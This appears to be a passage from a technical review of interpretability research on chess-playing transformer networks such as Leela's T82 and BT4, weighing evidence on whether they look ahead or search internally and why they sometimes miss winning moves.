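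Jenner considers the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". People who worry about learned optimizers are worried about networks that search with an explicit objective. His group didn't look for such an objective in T82, and he thinks T82 is unlikely to have one. Even if T82 does search, it could be following chess-specific rules that never represent the goal of winning.

One reader was more optimistic, suggesting that similar methods could reveal what a future AI system is planning even if it has no explicit objective. Jenner accepted that an explicit objective might matter less than he had implied. But his group had unusual advantages, such as an exact description of the game and much stronger engines that could identify the right line. Even with these advantages, he doubts that they could have determined from their results whether Leela was trying to win or pursuing some other objective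 that usually leads to winning.

### The objection that these are long patterns

Another reader of the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that T82 may have learned patterns that span several moves. The network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king on h8 can't go to g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

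Such a pattern would explain all three findings. It works only if the rook can use h4, so overwriting h4 would disrupt it. L12H12 would carry the result to g6, where the network scores the knight move, and a probe could find h4 because the pattern singles it out. The critic concludes that these methods can't distinguish patterns from look-ahead even in principle, because both need the same information and differ only in how the network obtains it.

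The difference should appear in new situations. Suppose no training game contained the bishop's retreat to h6. A network that relies on patterns would still play the knight move. A network that plays out the line could apply what it has learned about how bishops move in general, find that the bishop can block the check, and reject the knight move.

Jenner doubts that the two can be separated so sharply. A network could learn the trick for these exact squares, then for the mirror image, and then for any capture that is safe because the h-pawn can't leave its file. Each step would make the mechanism more general, and he guesses that T82 is somewhere in the middle. He also says the attention heads seem to do the same job across a wide range of positions.

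The critic proposed an experiment to distinguish between the two. A network would learn to choose the best move and to predict whether there is a forced mate, but its mate examples would leave out one tactical idea. If the network can look ahead, it could recognise mates that use the omitted idea by following its own best moves to the end. The critic expects it to fail almost every time. Jenner expects it to succeed if the idea is narrow but is unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

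Jenner's group and the critic disagree partly about what "look-ahead" means. A pattern that depends on the rook reaching h4 next move contains information about a future move, and the network acts on that information, which is enough for look-ahead as Jenner's group uses the term. The critic means something closer to a general learned search, which none of the three experiments demonstrates. The piece movement heads make it unlikely that every pattern has its own separate mechanism, but the critic accepts that patterns can share building blocks, such as a circuit that detects whether a bishop can reach a square. The evidence doesn't show whether T82 can combine such building blocks to evaluate a line unlike any in its training.

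### A test on composed problems

The critic later ran a test using Leela's value output, which estimates its winning chances. The estimate should be high if the network chooses the first move of a mate because it has found the mate, but may stay low if it only recognises a promising kind of move.

The test used composed problems from a German chess problem society. Composers like surprising first moves and unusual positions, so familiar patterns should help less than they do in puzzles taken from games. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 followed the normal rules and had a solution that Stockfish confirmed. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves.

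Leela's network found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, far more than random guessing would. But its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% for the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30% for those it failed. When White was far enough behind in material, the estimate fell to about zero even if the network chose the winning move. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. The critic concluded that calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but conceded that calculation might occasionally help.

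Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard, and that the network may have picked many of the right moves because they looked natural, without working out why they won. His group had tried to exclude such cases by discarding puzzles where Little Demon 2 gave the right move a meaningful probability. The critic had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that it would select the problems such networks find difficult. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may explain only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not think the test had ruled out a larger role.

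The result on length is weak evidence. As the critic points out, short problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to put the surprise in. On ordinary Lichess mates, Leela's BT4 network does worse as the mates get longer. The low winning chances are harder to dismiss. They suggest that the network usually didn't follow these lines to checkmate, even when it chose the right move. A search that worked in any position would have followed at least the short lines to mate.

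This doesn't carry over to the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues studied. They repeated their interventions on these puzzles, measuring the network's estimated chance of winning instead of its choice of move, and got similar results. Interfering with L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49 on average, about as much as it had lowered the log odds of the correct move. So in these puzzles the evaluation also depends on the follow-up, which a lucky guess at the first move would not explain. A multi-move pattern could still explain it, because both outputs share almost all of the network's layers.

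### Longer lines

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines, using the same modified network, and sorted the puzzles by numbering the landing squares in the order they first appear. In the example, the knight and the pawn that takes it both land on g6, and the rook lands on h4, so the puzzle belongs to group 112. If all three half-moves land on different squares, the puzzle belongs to group 123.

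The results vary widely between groups. In group 112, patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any head in the groups with three half-moves. In group 111, where every half-move lands on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. In groups 122 and 123, no head stands out. The averages that Jenner and colleagues report therefore mostly describe sacrifices, which make up most of their dataset.

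A similar order appears when the line continues to a fifth half-move:

| The last three half-moves | Three half-moves | Five half-moves | Effect of the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

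In group 11223, head L12H12 carries information from the fifth half-move's square directly to the first half-move's square. Cruz infers that the network has a general mechanism that works at different points in a line. There are exceptions, such as group 12334, and in some groups other heads do this instead. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't.

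This reuse counts against the idea that T82 stores long and short tricks separately. But it also differs from minimax, which passes a value back through the tree one half-move at a time. L12H12 takes in all its information at once, so it can't carry something from the fifth half-move to the third and then pass the result to the first. Its direct route looks more like collecting the relevant squares than working backwards through a tree, although later layers could do some of the working backwards.

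Cruz also claims that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead. This counts half-moves and includes the move the network is about to play, so the seventh is the player's fourth move. The evidence for the seventh half-move is weak, because patching its square has a small effect and a probe finds the square only slightly more often than it does in a random network. However, Cruz required T82 to give high probabilities only to the first three half-moves of these puzzles, so in some of them T82 might have played a different seventh half-move from the published one, which would lower the probe's score.

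The probes also found the opponent's replies, even though patching had shown no strong effect for them. In group 12345, the fourth half-move, a reply, was harder to decode than the player's fifth. The same fifth half-move can be good against several replies, so the network, unlike a program that plays out a line in order, may not need to settle on a reply first.

### Two lines at once

To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles where T82 gives each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of at least 30%. After each first move, the network had to give a high probability to one reply and one follow-up. The two first moves and the two follow-ups also had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles met these and several other conditions. Cruz then altered each board so that both first moves became much less attractive,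 and patched one square at a time.

Overwriting the landing square of B's follow-up often made the network more likely to play A, and overwriting the landing square of A's follow-up often made it more likely to play B. The effects are smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and the four groups for which Cruz shows results contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each. Still, the results suggest that the network's choice between two moves depends on what could happen later in both lines.

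The layers don't have to compare the lines to produce this result. If A and B are the only serious candidates, then

log(p_A / (1 − p_A)) ≈ z_A − z_B,

where p_A is the probability of A and z_A and z_B are the two moves' final scores. Anything that lowers B's score therefore raises the log odds of A by the same amount. A network that recognised two separate patterns and scored each move on its own would behave in the same way. In Cruz's ablations, L12H12 did carry information from each follow-up to its own first move, with little exchange between the lines.

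An explicit search can also evaluate each line separately and compare only the results, so this independence isn't evidence against learned search. Cruz's experiment adds some support for learned search because it found signs of two rival lines, whereas Jenner's group had looked at one. It doesn't show that the network evaluates the position at the end of each line, and Cruz acknowledges that the behaviour could be true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

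A hand-made position suggests that any such evaluation is unreliable. Cruz searched Lichess for puzzles in which two different first moves force mate by the third half-move, found none, and constructed some. In one simple example, T82 chose neither mate, although L12H12 weakly attended to the right squares in both lines. A search that had found either mate would have played it. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves, L12H12 attended to the right squares much more strongly and the network preferred the mates. Such positions may be so rare that none appeared in T82's training data.

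The 609 puzzles could provide a stronger test if an experimenter also measured T82's estimated chance of winning. This value output doesn't divide a fixed total between moves, so damaging one line doesn't automatically help the other. In the puzzles where the network rates both first moves, A and B, as winning, the experimenter would patch the follow-up to A, then the follow-up to B, then both. Jenner's group tried this in only a few positions, and the test would extend it to hundreds of puzzles. If the estimate fell only when both follow-ups were patched, T82 would be combining rival lines roughly as a search does when it takes a maximum.

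## What happens layer by layer inside Leela's network

Two further studies trace how a network's choice of move develops. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (August 2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off the move that T82 favours after each of its 15 layers. They found that the winning move often ranks first partway through the network and then falls behind another move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues broke the layers of Leela's larger BT4 network into interpretable parts and worked out which parts support which move.

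### Reading a move from an unfinished forward pass

T82 normally produces move probabilities only after its last layer. Each layer combines attention between squares with a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. If h stands for the contents of the squares, a layer computes

h′ = N(αh + attention(h)),
h_next = N(αh′ + feedforward(h′)),

where α is a constant of about 2.34 and N rescales the numbers with learned weights. To get a prediction after layer 6, say, Sandmann's team let the network run normally up to layer 6, then set the attention and feed-forward terms of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling. The policy output then gives the move T82 would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Researchers who study language models call this method the logit lens.

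The team entered these intermediate predictions in a tournament as separate players, with 400 games per pairing. Layer numbers start at 0:

| Prediction taken after | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5. It then gains only 124 points over the next six layers and 1,151 points over the last three. Puzzle solving also improves faster in the last layers, especially on hard puzzles, where it improves up to 24.8 times as fast as in the middle layers.

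The middle layers can do useful work during the plateau without raising playing strength. T82 scores a move only from its starting and destination squares. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, information about the mating square h4 therefore can't raise the knight move's score until the attention head L12H12 moves that information to g6. This head is in layer 12, where strength starts to climb. The timing is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the late gain, but much else changes in those layers too.

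The intermediate predictions also don't converge steadily on the final move. Through the middle layers, the ranking of the moves has almost nothing to do with the final ranking, although the probabilities are about as concentrated as they are at the end. In one puzzle that T82 solves, Black gives check with a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and Black's rook gives mate on h6:

| Black's move | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Complete network |
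|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to g3 (correct) | 26.7% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 49.2% | 87.6% |
| Queen to g1 (a losing check) | 22.7% | 49.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Rook to h6 | 2.6% | 9.4% | 51.7% | 9.6% | 0.2% |

Sandmann's team describe this as a progression through chess rules of thumb, from captures to checks to a positional rook move. Layer 12 may have another explanation, because the rook move to h6 is the solution's mating move, played one turn too early. T82 seems to keep information about a follow-up move on the square where it lands, and the policy output covers only moves for the current turn, so the method may make look-ahead appear as a preference for playing the rook move immediately. One puzzle can't settle this, but it would be easy to check whether the follow-up move tends to peak around layers 10 to 12 across all the puzzles where it is already legal.

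### Forgotten puzzles

The team call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer gets it right and the complete network doesn't. In their main example, Black can force mate in two by taking on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. T82 gives the capture 45.7% after layer 0 and 88.3% after layer 12. The figure falls to 30.6% after layer 13 and 5.8% at the end, when the network's top choice is to bring the queen back to c8 (37.0%).

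Such cases are fairly common. T82's policy fails about 1,140 of DeepMind's 10,000 test puzzles. In a later experiment, the team altered the network's activations and solved 519 of these failures, which made up 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. If F is the number of forgotten puzzles, then

0.624 F + 0.344 (1,140 − F) ≈ 519,

so F is about 450. That is 4.5% of all the puzzles and 40% of the network's failures.

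For closer study, the team applied filters like those Jenner's group used to the larger Lichess collection and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the complete network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

Some of these puzzles may be in the set by chance. With fifteen intermediate predictions, the network has many chances to rank the correct move first without having solved the puzzle, and the early layers tend to rank captures highly. The queen capture on f1 already ranked first after layer 0, which is probably too early for the network to have worked out a mate. The more convincing cases are the 3,781 puzzles (44%) where the correct move still ranks first after layer 13.

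### Whether the network looked ahead and still went wrong

Sandmann's team then repeated the three tests that Jenner's group had run on solved puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker results. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, overwriting the follow-up's landing square did more to lower the odds of the correct move than 95% of random patches did. Cutting the link in L12H12 from the follow-up's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the queen example, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

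The team also ran a stricter test of whether the intermediate layers need look-ahead to find the correct move. They took 2,068 puzzles where patching had found look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the same link. The correct move dropped from first in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. Cutting a second head's link as well raised the figure to 44.4%. So look-ahead is necessary in a good share of these puzzles, but the correct move still ranked first in more than half. The team treat their figures as lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes. It's also possible that a bias toward checks and captures is enough to rank the correct move first in many of the remaining puzzles.

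The paper states that in forgotten puzzles the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". T82's value output makes me-too agreement with that claim difficult, since it rarely registers a win:

| Average estimated chance of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the solution move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After the solution move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

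In the queen example, the estimate is 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it. A search that had followed the line to mate would have returned a value near 100% before the capture. The tests support a weaker claim, that the network holds information about the follow-up which favours the right move without establishing that the line wins. However, the value output also reads the last layer, so whatever lowers the move's ranking there may also keep the win from showing in the estimate. Reading the value output after each layer, as the team did for the policy, would help to separate these possibilities.

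### Why the right move loses its place

In the forgotten set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and the network ends up choosing a quiet move in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann's team attribute this to learned priors, or general preferences. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are bad, so a preference for safe moves is sensible on average but wrong in the positions that make good puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, until the final feed-forward step demotes it.

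To measure such preferences, the team used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older Stockfish, which score things like king safety and threats. For a term c, the preference of layer ℓ is

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, s is the current position and s_m is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that lowers king safety by 20 centipawns and 30% to a move that raises it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11. In T82, the early and middle layers favour making threats and exposing the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats, until all four concerns count about equally. That is a move from aggression towards balance, which the word "safety" slightly oversells.

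The team next tested whether this shift causes the failures. Using positions from ordinary play, they found the direction in T82's activations that gives more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. This raised the share of test puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same push recovered 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random pushes had much less effect.

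This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that caution suppresses solutions the network has already found, because with the push the network also solved a third of the puzzles that no layer had got right. A network that sacrifices more readily will do better on puzzles whether or not it has looked ahead, since puzzle sacrifices nearly always work. The push also made T82 fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. The most useful further test would be in ordinary games, where BT4 lost 258 Elo points after training on puzzles.

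Leela's training targets favor the correct move in these positions, so they don't explain why the network forgets it. When the team ran the search that generates those targets, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the prediction after layer 13 was closer to that target than the final prediction, so the last layer made the network worse at matching what it was trained to predict. The same layer adds almost 600 Elo points in games, which explains why training would keep it. Leela's full engine does recover forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would with the policy from layer 13.

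BT4 fails more than a quarter of mates in five, and DeepMind's transformer lost a bishop to a short trap. Given these results, neither failure shows that the network lacked information about the later moves, because other considerations may have outweighed it. But this can't be assumed for every mistake, since no layer finds the solution in about 60% of the puzzles T82 fails. And if a general preference for caution can override a forced mate, then whatever the layers do lacks a basic property of search, which is that a search that finds a forced mate plays it.

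DeepMind's network may not have the same bias. Sandmann's team found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks and suggests that similar conflicts may arise in DeepMind's. But the masters who reviewed the DeepMind network's games described frequent sacrifices, so if its late layers override good moves, the cause may be different.

### Splitting BT4 into readable parts

BT4 keeps 1,024 numbers for each square, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated computations. Lin's team therefore trained sparse replacement layers, which imitate the network's own layers using a much larger set of units of which only a few are active at once. They call these units features. For a feed-forward step with input x, the replacement computes

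z = Top-30(W_E x + b_E), ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

The first formula calculates 16,384 activations for a square and keeps the 30 largest. The second adds up their contributions to approximate the original output. A similar replacement for attention gives each feature its own pattern of links between squares. This pattern can show, for example, that a feature active on h7 gets its input from a bishop on d3.

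The team checked what features mean by writing rules and testing them on positions. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule perfectly. Tactical features matched less well. One marks squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate, and when it was active, its rule held 64.5% of the time. The replacements also copy the network imperfectly, accounting for at least 60% of the variation in each step's output. They do worst on attention in the middle layers, which is a problem for studying look-ahead.

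The team built what they call a reasoning pathway for a move by removing each active feature in turn and measuring the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features, up to 200 in the worked example below, and connected two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one by more than 10%. They made these changes in the original network, so a pathway describes BT4 itself and not just the copy.

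### A mate in one that BT4 misses

In the team's main example, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. The bishop protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight blocks the rook from capturing it. BT4 assigns the mate (Qxh7+) a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with the pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

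The pathway for the mating move contains both facts that make it work: the bishop on d3 controls h7, and Black's rook doesn't defend it. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the first fact. When Lin's team cut these links, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 23.4%. It fell to 0.7% when they subtracted twice each feature's contribution, but that also pushes the network in the opposite direction instead of only removing the information. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends along its row, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied its activation to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

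So BT4 has the relevant facts and still prefers another move. The team trace its hesitation to the pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate:

| Move | Original position | Pawn on g2 removed | Feature for that pawn removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In their account, the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, which draws the network towards conservative moves. They call this "defensive fixation". However, the evidence for the individual steps is weak. Removing the pawn raises the probability of the mating move by 63 percentage points, but weakening a feature that tracks whether the queen has protection in an exchange raised it by only 3.6. Copying a feature for enemy checks from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points.

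The scores behind these probabilities suggest a simpler explanation. Without the pawn, the score of the mating move rises by 1.55, while the scores of fxg7+ and Qxd7 fall by 4.55 and 3.37. Most of the change therefore comes from the two alternatives getting worse, as one would expect if they leave an unprotected queen or an exposed king. With the pawn in place, BT4 seems to rate all three moves highly and doesn't give checkmate absolute priority, whereas even a search of one half-move with a test for checkmate would.

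Some of the team's other examples involve moves further ahead. They traced the same knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner's group had used, and found features for a rook attack on h4 that feed back to g6. This extends the evidence of look-ahead from T82 to BT4, at least in one position. In another position, the pathway for a queen check on c4 includes a feature for the opponent's threat of mate, which the queen also stops. In a third, BT4 finds a difficult knight sacrifice on e5, and the pathway includes a later queen move to f7 and a likely reply by Black's queen. The team selected all these positions by hand, and their interpretation of a pathway depends partly on how they label its features.

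### Parallel evaluation and tree search

To find out whether BT4 works on its candidate moves separately, Lin's team compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions. They used three measures:

- Path overlap is the number of features that the two pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either. Each pathway contributes its 100 most influential features.
- Path cohesion is the average relative change in a feature when the team remove an earlier feature of the same pathway.
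- Path coupling is the same average for pairs of features from different pathways.

They called a position confident if the two probabilities differed by at least 80 percentage points, and confused if they differed by at most 20. The last column converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared features:

| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
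| Confident | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

In confident positions, features depend heavily on others that support the same move (cohesion is 67.1%) and hardly at all on those that support its rival (coupling is 1.8%). Cohesion also exceeds coupling in the other groups. Towards the last layer, nearly all the influence is concentrated on the squares where the move starts and lands, which is consistent with the late jump in T82's strength.

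The confident positions are less informative than they look. If the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, the second has a probability of at most 10%, but the team prefers moves above 25% because measurements for less likely ones are noisy. The design of the policy output also creates some of the separation. Two moves that start and land on different squares must get their final scores from different places, however the network arrived at them.

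BT4's parallel pathways fit Cruz's finding that T82 keeps two rival lines largely apart, and they are just as ambiguous, since either a tree search or a set of separate patterns could produce them. What distinguishes search is what happens within each branch and how the branches affect one another:

| Part of a tree search | Evidence in BT4 |
|---|---|
| Considers several first moves | Largely separate pathways for the top two moves |
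| Generates later moves | A few selected examples |
| Takes the opponent's best reply | Features for defended squares, and one example that includes a likely reply |
| Evaluates the end of each line | None |
| Uses one line's result to decide how far to search another | None, and low coupling makes it unlikely |

The missing values for individual lines matter most. BT4 has features that signal a good or bad position, but the ones the team describes in the last layer are spread over the whole board and reflect the position as a whole. The missed mate in one also suggests that BT4 doesn't assign values to individual lines, since that line should have had the highest possible value.

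### Studies of DeepMind's own network

No study appears to have tested DeepMind's transformer for look-ahead, although its weights are public. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (September 2026) reviews earlier work on the internals of chess networks and lists studies of AlphaZero, Leela, a language model trained on game records and a small network called Maia-3, but none of DeepMind's transformer.

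*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) seems to be the only study of the 270-million-parameter network's internals, but it addresses a different question. The researchers trained probes on the network to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a strong square for a knight). The probes reached 70% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5 but only 50% to 65% by layer 15. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

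The decline in the probe's ability to spot an outpost may have a more ordinary explanation. The network's only task is to output the value of one given move. Early layers still hold the board much as it came in, so a probe can learn to spot an outpost from the arrangement of the pieces. By layer 15 that arrangement is no longer needed, and the network may have condensed it into a value. Such a decline would be compatible with pattern recognition, look-ahead or search.

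Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Fischer random chess. They report that accuracy drops by 10% to 20%, which they take as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. In their detailed results, the drop for probes trained on normal chess ranges from 1 to 12 percentage points. Because these probes were not trained on Fischer random positions, part of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network.

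A direct test should be possible, because DeepMind's network also has a separate token for each square. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, an experimenter could have the network evaluate the knight move to g6 and overwrite its information about h4 at each layer in turn. If this made the predicted value fall sharply, and overwriting other squares had much less effect, the network would be using information about the square of a move still two half-moves away.
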